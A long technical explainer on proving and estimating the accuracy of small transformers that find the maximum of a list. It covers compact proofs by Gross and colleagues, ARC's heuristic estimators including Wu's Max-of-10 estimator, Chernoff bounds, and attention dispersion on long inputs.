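A single failed case can exclude many lists from the proven total. In the example with a maximum of 40, the two failed filler values exclude 468 lists, although only six of those have two equal fillers. The model may get most of the other 462 right.

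The algorithm also compares the maximum with a single hypothetical wrong answer, because testing each wrong answer separately would make the computation grow with v⁴. For each token in the list, it finds the wrong answer that gains most on the maximum when the head attends to that token. It adds up these gains, weighted by attention, even if they belong to different answers, and then adds the most that the direct path could give any wrong answer. The averaging argument still works because each token contributes one fixed term.

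With ideal copying and no direct path, the test counts all attention on items other than the maximum toward a single imaginary rival, so a list passes only if its maximum gets more than half the attention. A list of ten in which the 63 gets 45% of the attention and the 62s get 40% would fail, although the model answers it correctly. In longer lists, more attention goes to items other than the maximum, which may partly explain why the bound falls from 95.3% to 88.4% as K grows.

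In the trained models, the test is stricter still. When the head attends only to the maximum, the maximum's output logit is typically about 7 above its nearest competitor. When the head attends only to another token, that token's output logit is on average 21.7 above the maximum's. If these figures hold throughout, and the direct path and position terms are negligible, the maximum needs at least 21.7/(21.7 + 7) = 76% of the attention to pass. At a step of 1.236, with the last token either equal to the maximum or far below it, the cases come out as follows:

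| Fillers | Copies of m | Attention weight on m | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One m − 1 | 2 | 87% | Yes |
| Two m − 1 | 1 | 63% | No |
| Three m − 1 | 1 | 53% | No |
| Two m − 2 | 1 | 86% | Yes |
| Three m − 2 | 1 | 80% | Yes |

If m − 1 fails as a filler whenever the list has only one copy of m, the proof cannot certify any list that has a single maximum and at least one m − 1 among its first three tokens. There are 756,063 such lists, or 4.5% of the total, which is close to the observed loss of 4.6 points. The models answer nearly all of these lists correctly, since they make only about 13,400 errors on average across all lists.

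The close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation applies a few typical figures to every token. Still, it suggests that most of the loss comes from correct answers on lists with a close rival, and little from the models' mistakes. Printing the failed cases for one model would show whether this is true.

### Replacing unexplained parts with their worst values

An ordinary ablation takes whatever an explanation of the model leaves out and replaces it with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the accuracy barely changes, the omitted parts probably don't matter much.

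The cubic proof also replaces the position terms, but with their most harmful values, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. For the list with one 63 and three 62s, setting the position terms to zero gives the 63 a weight of 53% and a lead of 1.5 in every order, so all three orders appear to be right, although one is wrong. Pessimal ablation uses the order with a lead of −2.9, so it counts all three as wrong, although two are right.

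An ordinary ablation measures the accuracy of an altered model, which can be slightly higher than the original's, as it was when Gross and colleagues removed the position terms from the attention scores. Its result therefore can't serve as a lower bound. A pessimal ablation can never overstate the accuracy, but its result can be far too low. Finding the worst values for every list separately could also take as long as brute force. The cubic proof avoids this by finding the worst order for each pure sequence and applying the result to all the lists that sequence covers.

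The bound also depends on how much of the model the proof treats as unexplained. If the proof allowed the attention weights to take any values, the worst case would put no weight on the maximum, and the bound would be 0%. The cubic proof therefore keeps the exact attention score for every pair of tokens and the exact entries of the OV circuit.

The proof relies only on the split into three paths, not on scores rising with the size of the integer or on the head copying what it attends to. It gives a high bound only if the position terms are small. Shorter proofs also have to use the rising scores, because checking every combination of maximum, last token and filler would take too much computation.

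## Shortening the proof with low-rank structure

The cubic proof takes about 34 million operations to establish its bound of 95.3% on Max-of-4, mostly to check every combination of a maximum, a last token and a filler value. Gross and colleagues also wrote 100 shorter variants, which they call sub-cubic. None of these loops over three tokens at once, and some also avoid multiplying out one or two of the 64-by-64 tables. Each shortcut replaces an exact calculation with a worst case, so the bound stays nearly as strong only if the part being simplified hardly varies.

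### One case for all small tokens

The first shortcut removes the loop over filler values. For each maximum m, last token q and number of smaller tokens, the proof sets a gap g. It is limited to lists in which every token below m is at least g below it, and a single check covers all of them. This reduces the number of cases from 178,816 to about 6,300.

The check uses worst-case values for the smaller tokens. It gives each one the highest attention score of any token up to m − g and the largest difference between two entries in any of those tokens' OV rows, even if the score and the row belong to different tokens.

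This is affordable because attention scores rise with the integer in almost the same way for every last token. A token far enough below the maximum gets so little attention that its OV row hardly matters. In the closely examined model, the highest and lowest entries in an OV row typically differ by 43, and scores rise by 1.22 per integer:

| Distance below the maximum | Attention relative to the maximum | Largest typical gain for a wrong answer |
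| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.295 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.3 |

The maximum's own contribution gives it a lead of about 7, on the same scale as the gains in the last column. Three tokens that are 2 below the maximum could together add 11 to a wrong answer, so the check fails. If they are 3 below, they could add only 3.3, so the check passes if the direct path doesn't add too much.

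In the earlier example with a maximum of 40 and two fillers, one successful check with a gap of 3 certifies all 4,332 lists whose fillers are 37 or less. The proof counts lists with a 38 or 39 among the fillers as wrong, without checking them. If it used a gap of g everywhere, it could certify at most about ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of all lists, which is 88% for a gap of 3 and 77% for a gap of 5.

The gaps in the closely examined model are mostly between 1 and 5, and Gross and colleagues estimate that relying on them leaves out about 6.9% of lists. Finding the gaps by a naive search takes longer than brute force, but the search doesn't count towards the length of the proof because anyone checking the proof needs only the finished table of gaps.

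### Bounding the direct path with averages

Adding the direct path to the OV circuit creates a second triple loop. The direct path's contribution to a wrong answer depends on the last token, and the OV circuit's depends on the maximum, so checking every sum means looping over every combination of last token, maximum and wrong answer.

One could avoid the loop by taking the worst value of each contribution separately. In the following made-up example, the head attends only to the maximum, and the direct path adds nothing to the maximum's output logit. Each OV entry is the wrong answer's lead over the maximum, so a negative total means the model answers correctly.

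| | Wrong answer 10 | Wrong answer 30 | Wrong answer 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct path, last token 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Direct path, last token 20 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of the direct path | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| OV circuit, maximum 60 | −4 | −5 | −9 |
| OV circuit, maximum 61 | −5 | −7 | −8 |

The highest of the 12 possible totals is −2, so the model is always right. Taking the worst values separately gives 6 − 4 = 2, which suggests that the model could be wrong. But the 6 belongs to the wrong answer 50 and the −4 to the wrong answer 10, so no real case combines them.

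The mean-plus-difference trick keeps most of the direct path matched to the right answer. It first adds each column's average direct-path entry to the OV entries in that column. The highest sum is 3 − 5 = −2. It then adds the largest amount by which any direct-path entry exceeds its column's average, which is 0.5. The total is −1.5, slightly worse than the true −2 but still negative.

In general, for any function h,

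max of f(x, y) + g(y, z) ≤ max of (h(y) + g(y, z)) + max of (f(x, y) − h(y))

The average of f over x is one choice for h. With 64 values for each variable, computing the right-hand side takes 2 × 4,096 sums instead of 262,144. The bound exceeds the true maximum by at most twice the largest difference between f and h, so it is tight when f hardly depends on x. If f varies a lot with x, the bound can be worse than the one from separate worst values.

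In the Max-of-4 models, neither the direct path nor the attention weights vary much with the last token, and Gross and colleagues average both over it. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy, from 0.349 to 0.702. The trick helps less on longer lists:

| K | Sub-cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound without averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.702 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.705 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.486 |

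At K = 4, the sub-cubic proof takes about 2 million operations, 16 times fewer than the cubic proof, but its bound is 25 percentage points lower. If the closely examined model is typical, the lists left out by the gaps account for only about 7 of those points. Most of the rest probably comes from combining worst cases that never occur together.

### Splitting the QK circuit

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the QK and OV circuits and the direct path. For a vocabulary of size v and vectors of length d, computing each table takes work proportional to v² · d. The QK circuit is the easiest of the three to simplify because it is so close to rank one.

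To use this in a proof, Gross and colleagues split the QK circuit into a part they compute exactly and an error table they only bound. They remove the two leading components from each of the query-side and key-side embedding matrices, and the leading component from each of the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out the pieces gives 36 products. Thirty-five contain a rank-one factor, so they take few operations to compute exactly. The last is the error table, the product of the four remainders, whose entries look like random noise.

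Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the proof needs only a limit on the error table's row difference, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row. If the row difference is at most E, the true score gap between two tokens is within E of the gap in the exact part.

A simple inequality limits the row difference of a matrix product AB without computing the product. Let ρₖ be the difference between the highest and lowest entries in row k of B. Then for every row r,

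row difference of AB in row r ≤ |A[r, 1]| · ρ₁ + |A[r, 2]| · ρ₂ + …

The difference between entries i and j of that row is A[r, 1] · (B[1, i] − B[1, j]) + A[r, 2] · (B[2, i] − B[2, j]) + …, and the kth bracket is at most ρₖ. For a 64-by-32 matrix times a 32-by-64 matrix, bounding the differences this way takes 2,048 multiplications and a scan of B, compared with 131,072 multiplications for the full product.

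The inequality ignores cancellation. If a row of A is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (0, 1), the product is (0, 0) and its row difference is 0, but the bound is 1 + 1 = 2.

### How the errors compound

*Compact Proofs*, the Topos Institute slides by Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024), compares several ways to bound the row difference of the error table. The exact calculation gives about 1.8. Applying the inequality one matrix at a time, without multiplying any of them together, gives a bound of about 97.

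The table gives more figures from Gross and colleagues for the same model. The last column shows each figure divided by √32, which converts it to a difference in attention score.

| Method | Bound on the row difference | Difference in attention score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.33 |
| Double the largest entry of the product | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Multiply down to two matrices, then use the inequality | 7.94 | 1.4 |
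| The same, after removing two components from all four matrices | 5.67 | 1.0 |
| Largest singular value of the product, times √2 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| Product of the four largest singular values, times √2 | 43 | 7.6 |
| Apply the inequality matrix by matrix | 97 | 17 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms, times √2 | 2,732 | 483 |

(A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

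The true error is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring integers, so it hardly affects which token gets the most attention. A bound of 17 is as large as 14 steps, so the proof can't rule out a 50 scoring higher than a 63.

The bound grows so much because it adds up absolute values at every multiplication. When 32 terms of similar size have random signs, their sum is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times the size of one term, but the inequality has to allow for a sum 32 times that size. Three multiplications compound this overestimate, and in this model the final bound is 52 times the true value.

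Gross and colleagues tested whether the remainders behave like noise by replacing their entries with random draws from the same distribution. The row difference of the product then averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the error has some structure. The error is larger for large integers, which may be because large maximums tend to have more space below them, which leaves room for more error. Nobody has used this observation to derive a better bound.

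### The ladder of bounds

The same methods can simplify the direct path. The next table shows how the work for each part grows and the average accuracy that the proof guarantees over the 151 models:

| Proof | QK circuit | Direct path | Accuracy bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-cubic | v² · d | v² · d | 0.702 |
| Low-rank QK circuit | v · d² | v² · d | 0.675 |
| Low-rank direct path | v² · d | v · d | 0.633 |
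| Both low-rank | v · d² | v · d | 0.610 |
| Cheapest QK circuit | v · d | v² · d | 0.316 |
| Cheapest QK circuit and direct path | v · d | v · d | 0.283 |

The large drop comes from bounding the QK error matrix by matrix. A rough calculation gives drops of similar size. If the gap were the same for every list, a bound of 0.702 would correspond to a gap of about 6.4. An extra error of 1.0 in the attention scores widens the gap by 0.8 integers, to 7.2, and lowers the bound to 0.66. An error of 17 widens it by 14 and lowers the bound to 0.23, somewhat below the reported 0.316.

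Some variants have bounds close to zero. One that simplifies the direct path using only singular values has a bound of 0.0000034, or about 57 lists. Those are probably lists with four copies of one integer, since 57 is close to the number of integers that the OV circuit copies correctly.

The low-rank proofs save no work at this vocabulary size. Every proof in the table takes between 2 and 4 million operations, and the low-rank QK proof takes slightly more than the plain sub-cubic one. The low-rank proofs don't improve the overall growth rate either, because they all still multiply out the OV circuit, which takes v² · d operations.

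If the proofs rely on the QK circuit being close to rank one, they should work better for models where it is closer. Gross and colleagues compared each model's bound with the ratio of the circuit's two largest singular values. The trend was clearest for proofs that bound the error by its largest singular value, where the ratio explained 41% of the variation between models (R² = 0.41). Raising the ratio by one standard deviation raised the bound, as a share of the true accuracy, by about 0.026. In the other settings, with longer lists and in one case a larger vocabulary, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42.

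The trend follows partly from the method. After removing the rank-one part, the largest singular value of the error is the second singular value of the original table. The proof multiplies this value by √2 to get its error bound, so a smaller second singular value tightens the proof. The result confirms that the accuracy of this one simplification matters, but it provides little evidence about whether better explanations give tighter bounds in general.

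### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues suggest judging an explanation of a model by how short a proof it allows and how tight a bound that proof gives. Gross argues that the usual tests check only whether an explanation matches what the model does. A record of the model running on every input would pass those tests perfectly without explaining anything, but it would be an extremely long proof.

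To measure how much understanding a proof uses, Gross and colleagues define its unexplained dimensionality as the number of values one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Brute force treats the model as a black box that returns 64 output logits for each of 64⁴ lists, so it leaves 2³⁰ values unexplained. The cubic proof needs only three 64-by-64 tables and two small position tables, which contain 12,800 values in total, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs leave about 2¹² or 2¹³ values unexplained.

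Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer values unexplained, but nearly all of the reduction comes from splitting the model into three paths, which is possible for any model with this architecture. The model has 8,320 weights, or about 2¹³, so the sub-cubic proofs leave roughly as many values unexplained as there are weights. A complete explanation based on evenly spaced scores and ideal copying would need only two numbers: the step between scores and the lead that copying gives the copied item.

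The count can rise with further simplification, from about 2¹² for the proof with a low-rank QK circuit to about 2¹³ for the proof that also simplifies the direct path.

The link between proofs and understanding is easier to see in particular parts of the model. Averaging the direct path's rows barely lowers the bound, so the direct path must depend little on the last token. Similarly, if subtracting an average from the embeddings improves a bound, the embeddings share a component that the later matrices don't filter out.

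The OV circuit is the part of the proof that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten, and they connect this to not knowing how the circuit copies. A rank-one table can't copy, for the same reason that it can't select the next larger token. The circuit has to copy nearly 64 integers through 32-entry vectors, and no one has found a simple rule for how the trained weights do this. Gross and colleagues were working on a method based on convex hulls, which suits the problem because an integer can have the highest output logit only if its unembedding vector lies furthest in the direction of the head's output.

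This failure has two possible explanations. Gross concludes that failing to shorten a proof shows a lack of understanding. But Gross and colleagues also speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors in a network don't add up. If so, a proof can stay long even when researchers understand everything about the model that has a simple explanation, and they can't tell from its length whether they have missed a short explanation or none exists.

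The bounds also depend on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The inequality for row differences cuts the error bound from 2,732 to 97 without any new knowledge of the head. In an earlier talk, Gross reported sub-cubic bounds of 54.5 to 56.9% for what appears to be one model, compared with the later average of 70.2%. The models may differ, but some of the improvement probably came from better proof techniques. A bound is therefore only a minimum for what a good explanation could achieve, so a low bound is weak evidence against the explanation.

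Across all the proofs, the ones that use more understanding of the model have worse bounds because they also simplify more. Comparisons are meaningful only between proofs of similar length. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the model. They already knew how the head found the maximum, so Max-of-K mainly tests whether a known explanation can shorten a proof.

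Networks that are harder to interpret would test the claim better. Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to a one-layer transformer with an MLP, trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Gibson and colleagues suggest compressing MLPs by treating what they compute as integration. This would address a gap in the Max-of-K work, whose model is linear except for softmax.

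They also propose comparing interpretation methods on networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition and combining permutations. If two explanations match a network's behaviour, the better one should allow a tighter bound at the same proof length. This result would support the measure more strongly than the Max-of-K correlations do, especially if other evidence favoured the same explanation.

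Gross and colleagues wrote their arguments by hand and only sketch the proof that the sub-cubic algorithm gives a valid bound. An error in the argument or the code could make a reported bound too high. Machine-checking would make the guarantees more reliable, but it wouldn't show that short proofs measure understanding. Gibson and colleagues list automatic formalisation, which would put such arguments into a form software can check, as an open problem.

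They also list compounding errors as a problem, since the loss could grow exponentially with the number of layers. They suggest fine-tuning the model to reduce its noise, which would keep the worst-case guarantee but apply it to a different model. Their other suggestions are sampling and heuristic arguments, which estimate how errors usually combine instead of assuming the worst.

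## Estimating accuracy without a worst-case proof

A proof must hold even in the worst case for anything it doesn't track. In the Max-of-4 proofs that take the least compute, this requirement lowers the guaranteed accuracy to below 30%, even though the models get 99.9% of lists right. An estimate is instead based on typical behavior for whatever it doesn't track. It is usually closer to the true accuracy, but it can be too high as well as too low, and it has no guaranteed bound on its error.

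The Alignment Research Center (ARC) develops estimates that don't require a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives one tenth as a best guess, to be revised if someone finds a pattern.

The most common assumption is that two quantities are independent unless someone has pointed out a link between them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) sets out what a general estimator based on this idea should do, and lists finding one as an open problem. The assumption can produce large errors. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the rules for the 27 rows, columns and boxes as independent. The estimate is 0.00003, and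 the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

### Wu's estimator for Max-of-10

Wu built an estimator for the Max-of-10 model described earlier, which takes ten different integers from 1 to 64. It estimates the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For each possible maximum v, the estimator goes through four steps:

1. It fixes the last token and uses the QK circuit to find how the attention scores of v and of a randomly chosen rival are distributed.
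2. It converts the scores into attention weights and averages over all possible last tokens.
3. It combines the weights with the OV circuit and the direct path to get a distribution for each of the 64 output logits.
4. It passes the output logits through the final softmax and takes the mean probability of v.

The overall estimate weights each v by how often it is the maximum. For 64, that is 10/64, or 15.6% of lists.

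Tracking full distributions would take too long, so the estimator divides each one into ten equally likely bins and keeps only the average of each bin. To add two quantities, it assumes they are independent and adds each of the first quantity's ten averages to each of the second's, which gives 100 sums. It then sorts the sums, groups them into ten new bins and averages each bin.

Suppose the maximum is 41 and the scores rise by 1.236 per integer, as in the average Max-of-4 head. A rival is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 40, so each bin covers four integers. The top bin, 37 to 40, scores 3.09 below the maximum on average, and its exponential is e^(−3.09) = 0.0455 times the maximum's. The table shows the four highest bins for one rival and for the sum of two:

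| Bin | One rival | Two rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest 10% | 0.0455 | 0.0501 |
| Second 10% | 0.0003 | 0.0410 |
| Third 10% | 0.000002 | 0.0003 |
| Fourth 10% | 0.00000002 | 0.0002 |

One of the 100 sums for two rivals combines two top bins and is 0.091. Another 18 combine a top bin with a much smaller value and are about 0.0455 each. The ten largest sums average 0.0501.

Doubling twice more gives the distribution for eight rivals, and adding one more gives it for all nine. If R is the sum over all nine, the weight on the maximum is 1/(1 + R), which averages 96.2% over the bins.

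### Where the approximations fail

The true average for these scores is 92.6%, so the estimator detects only about half the leak. Nearly all of this error comes from the bins, since assuming independent rivals without bins would give an average of 92.8%. The four integers in the top bin have exponentials of 0.291, 0.084, 0.025 and 0.007, which average 0.102, but the estimator averages their scores before taking the exponential and gets 0.0455. Wu found that using more bins consistently lowered the estimate, which fits the explanation that the estimator misses part of the leak when bins are coarse.

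Treating the rivals as independent in the softmax denominator ignores that two rivals can't both be 40, but this changes the average weight by only 0.2 percentage points. The assumption causes a larger error in the third step, where the estimator treats a rival's attention weight as independent of the rival's integer, even though the weight depends almost entirely on that integer.

In the example, the integer 40 gets 5.0% of the attention on average, counting lists that don't contain it. If weight and identity were independent, the 7.4% of attention that leaks would be spread evenly over the 40 smaller integers, giving each 0.18%. Assuming independence therefore understates the attention on 40, the most dangerous wrong answer, by a factor of about 27. With a copying OV circuit, this makes the estimated accuracy too high.

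The estimator also treats the maximum's contribution to an output logit as independent of the rivals'. Attention weights add up to 1, so when the maximum gets less weight, the rivals get more. By ignoring this link, the estimator misses some of the lists on which both changes hurt the correct answer.

### How close the estimates came

For the trained model, the estimated accuracy was 0.99992 and the true accuracy was 0.99990. This is a weak test, because always estimating 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. Wu also made 100 copies of the model and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight. For these copies, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points higher than the accuracies measured on 10,000 lists per copy.

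According to ARC, Wu's estimator roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy than the cubic bound, which is 91.4% for ten integers. Wu's estimate and the bound aren't fully comparable, because the proof counts correct answers on lists that may contain repeats, while Wu averages probabilities on lists that don't.

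Anyone who writes an estimator could keep changing its assumptions until the answer looked right. Wu argues that the method left little room for this because it has few adjustable settings and its accuracy played no part in choosing them. ARC has proposed a stricter check called surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how much an explanation had to get right by luck and how surprising the model's behaviour remains once the explanation is known. Wu suspects that the Max-of-10 estimator's total would exceed the limit, which is roughly the number of weights in the model.

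### Sampling at equal cost

Plain sampling runs the model on random lists and averages the results. With N lists, its expected squared error is the variance of a single result divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses sampling as the standard for other estimators. A competing method's expected squared error should be no larger than sampling's when both use the same amount of computation.

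Wu did not make this comparison, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. An average error of 2.5 percentage points means an average squared error of at least 0.025² = 0.000625. The variance of a probability is at most 0.25, so sampling needs no more than 0.25/0.000625 = 400 lists to do as well. Wu's estimator took about three seconds per model. A model with about 8,500 weights can process 400 lists in a small fraction of that time, so sampling is clearly better on the noisy copies. Faster code or a correction for the known bias would narrow the difference.

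The estimator looks better on the trained model, where its error was about 0.00002. If all the lost probability came from a few lists that the model gets completely wrong, sampling would need about 250,000 lists to be that accurate. But one close result could be luck, especially since the estimator tends to overestimate.

### Bounding the chance of an unusual list

A probabilistic argument can give a proven lower bound on accuracy without checking individual lists. It uses a set of typical lists that the model answers correctly, and an upper bound on the probability that a random list falls outside that set.

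Fix the maximum m, the last token and a wrong answer k, and take the same sum as in the argument for pure sequences:

T = g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)

The wrong answer wins only if T is positive. Position multiplies each token's term by a fixed factor, and adding the largest effect that position could have on the output makes T an upper limit. For any positive number λ, e^(λT) is at least 1 whenever T is zero or more, so

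P(T ≥ 0) ≤ average of e^(λT) = (average of e^(λg(x₁))) × … × (average of e^(λg(xₙ)))

This is a Chernoff bound. A computer can search for the λ that minimizes the bound, and a poor choice gives a weaker bound that is still valid. The average splits into a product because the tokens in a random list are independent. Fixing the maximum makes them slightly dependent, but treating each possible set of positions for the maximum separately restores independence.

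Let B(k, m) be the resulting bound on the chance that k beats m. The chance that any wrong answer wins is at most the sum of the separate chances, so

accuracy ≥ sum over m of P(m) · (1 − sum over k of B(k, m))

where P(m) is the chance that m is the maximum. Every step is rigorous apart from rounding errors in the computation. Adding up the chances double-counts lists on which several wrong answers beat the maximum, but usually only one does.

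For a numerical example, take a head with ideal copying, a step of 1.236, no direct path and no position terms. Each 63 then outweighs 3.44 copies of 62. The table gives the share of random lists that contain a 63 but on which 62 wins:

| List length | True share | Chernoff bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 1.0% |

In a list of 20, four copies of 62 are very rare. A list of 100 often has a single 63, and four or more 62s are then fairly common. A list of 1,000 has about 16 of each, so their ratio is rarely far from 1. Beyond that length, the bound shrinks by a factor of about ten for every 500 items added.

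The method therefore suits long lists, where computing the product still only requires averaging over at most 64 integers for each position. For short lists, counting the failures directly is easier, and the bound for 100 items is too loose to be very useful.

At 5,000 items, the bound for the same head is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. Matching this by sampling would take about 33 billion lists of 5,000 integers each, all without a failure, because from N such lists we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

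Wu's estimator can't guarantee a failure rate, but unlike sampling, it can be used to train a model. A tiny change in a model's weights almost never changes its answer on a given list, so the accuracy measured on a sample has a gradient of zero. Wu explains that an estimate made by following the computation through the network can change smoothly with the weights, which gives a gradient that training can use.

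### Later tests on the second-largest number

In the 2025 thesis, Wu tried such training on small recurrent networks that had to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. Each neuron is either on or off at each step, and the network is linear across inputs that produce the same on-off pattern. There are at most 4,096 patterns with four neurons and three numbers, but up to 2¹⁶⁰ with 16 neurons and ten numbers.

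Wu's estimator drops the least likely patterns and approximates the rest with normal distributions. Networks trained on it were often more accurate than those trained on the usual cross-entropy loss, though some sampling-based methods did even better.

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of small models for testing how well researchers understand them. ARC's *AlgZoo* compares estimates with sampling on three of the recurrent networks:

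| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equally efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate yet |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The smallest network compares x₀ and x₁ using the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients depend on which neurons are on. In four of the six regions of possible inputs, the sign is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in a sliver where the numbers are almost equal. The slivers make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or about one in 13,000, which is close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to estimate the rate as precisely.

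For the network with 432 weights, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. Several track the largest number so far, or the largest with one item left out. A hand-built 22-neuron network based on this idea reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other neurons are densely connected, and small errors in the approximations build up, so this partial explanation doesn't yield a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC has issued an open challenge to estimate that accuracy as well as sampling does. It suggests scoring each method by its average squared error on copies of the network with added noise, much as Wu tested the Max-of-10 estimator.

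Estimates have done better on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a large advantage over sampling for wide MLPs. ARC acknowledges that these methods break down as the networks get deeper. Training also creates links between weights that a method for random networks would miss. A researcher at ARC writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand how to find such links and build them into an estimate in any non-trivial case.

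## Keeping the head sharp on longer lists

A head trained on lists of up to 16 items may later have to find the largest of 1,000 or 100,000. Its weight matrices don't change, so its attention scores stay in the same range while more tokens share the same total attention.

### Why every weight shrinks

Suppose a head's attention scores always lie between a and b, so that the score spread is at most δ = b − a. In the softmax formula, a token's own exponential is at most exp(b/τ). The denominator has n terms, and each is at least exp(a/τ). Therefore

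weight ≤ exp(b/τ) / (n · exp(a/τ)) = exp(δ/τ) / n

Swapping a and b gives a lower bound of exp(−δ/τ)/n on each weight. If δ and τ stay fixed as the list grows, every weight lies between two fixed multiples of 1/n. This is the dispersion lemma of Veličković and colleagues.

The lemma's limit is slightly loose because it counts the token itself among the low-scoring tokens. A token gets the most attention when it scores b and the other n − 1 tokens all score a, which gives it an attention weight of exp(δ/τ)/(exp(δ/τ) + n − 1). The table applies this formula at temperature 1 to the spreads given earlier for the Gemma models and to a Max-of-K head with steps of 1.236.

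| Head | Score spread | Largest possible weight at 4,000 tokens | List length at which it falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, Gemma 2B | 5.69 | 6.9% | 297 |
| Widest, Gemma 2B | 14.78 | 99.8% | 2.6 million |
| Widest, Gemma 7B | 32.74 | almost 100% | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Max-of-K, step 1.236 | 77.9 | almost 100% | 6.6 × 10³³ |

A head with Gemma 2B's average spread can't put more than about 7% of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. For the heads with the widest spreads, the lemma sets no practical limit at any length in use today. These heads can still lose focus at much shorter lengths than the lemma implies, because in practice the other tokens rarely all have the lowest possible score.

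The lemma needs a limit on the spread that holds for every list length. Veličković and colleagues prove that such a limit exists for any transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention. Since the vocabulary is finite, the input vectors lie in a closed, bounded region. A continuous feedforward layer maps this region to another closed, bounded region. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of its values, which lie within the smallest convex region containing those values. None of these regions depends on the number of tokens, so the queries, the keys and their dot products stay within fixed limits at every layer.

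The theorem follows from the lemma. For any temperature and any ε above zero, every weight in every head that attends to the whole list falls below ε once the list is longer than exp(δ/τ)/ε. The argument still holds with position embeddings that stay within a fixed range, but not with an embedding entry that holds the position number, because the spread can then grow with the list.

Dispersion in one layer can speed up dispersion in the next. In a model without residual connections where every position attends to the whole list, a fully dispersed layer gives every position the same average vector, so all scores in the next layer are equal. Residual connections prevent this by preserving each token's own vector, and later weight matrices can widen the spread of scores again. The theorem guarantees that each of these heads eventually disperses, but not in what order.

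### When dispersion changes the answer

A small weight on each token doesn't necessarily mean a small weight on the maximum. As calculated earlier, the 63s together get 71% at a step of 1.236 if every integer from 0 to 63 makes up the same share of the list. That total is the same at any length, although each 63 gets less and less:

| List length | Each 63, equal shares of all integers | All 63s together | A single 63, all other items 62 |
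| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 640 | 7.1% | 71% | 0.54% |
| 6,400 | 0.71% | 71% | 0.054% |
| 64,000 | 0.071% | 71% | 0.0054% |

The longest list contains 1,000 copies of 63, so even averaging hard attention would give each copy only 0.1% of the attention. With a copying OV circuit, the output logits depend on the total attention to each integer, so the answer stays correct.

The last column shows the damaging case, in which a single maximum has more and more items just below it. If a fraction p of the list is 63 and the rest is 62, ideal copying gives the right answer only when p is above 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the step. This threshold is 22.5% at a step of 1.236 and 0.33% at a step of 5.7. A single 63 falls below either threshold once the list is long enough.

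Veličković and colleagues use this kind of list to prove that dispersion must eventually cause errors. They compare two lists. One contains a single copy of a larger value and n − 1 copies of a smaller one, and the other contains only the smaller value. As n grows, the larger value's weight falls below the smallest difference the computer can represent. The head then produces the same output for both lists, so the model must get at least one of them wrong. The proof still works if the larger value's weight shrinks more slowly than the other weights, for example in proportion to (ln n)/n.

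If a list contains one 63 and the rest are 62s, with a step of 1.236, the outputs become identical in 32-bit arithmetic only at nearly 60 million items. With ideal copying, though, four 62s are enough to make the model answer 62. The proof shows that failure is unavoidable, but the model can fail on far shorter lists than the proof implies.

### A head trained on up to 16 items

In the max-retrieval experiment by Veličković and colleagues, a model with a single attention head must output which of ten labels the highest-priority item in a list has. A small MLP processes each item before the head, and another turns the head's output into an answer. They trained the model for 100,000 steps, each on 128 lists of 5 to 16 items, and tested it on lists up to 1,000 times longer than those it trained on.

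| Items | Accuracy, average of ten seeds | Average gap between the top two priorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 98.6% | 0.059 |
| 64 | 94.3% | 0.015 |
| 256 | 81.3% | 0.0039 |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 0.00098 |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 0.00024 |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 0.00006 |

At 16,384 items, the model does little better than guessing, which would get 10% right. Its attention focuses clearly on the right item in lists of 16 but spreads almost evenly across the longest lists.

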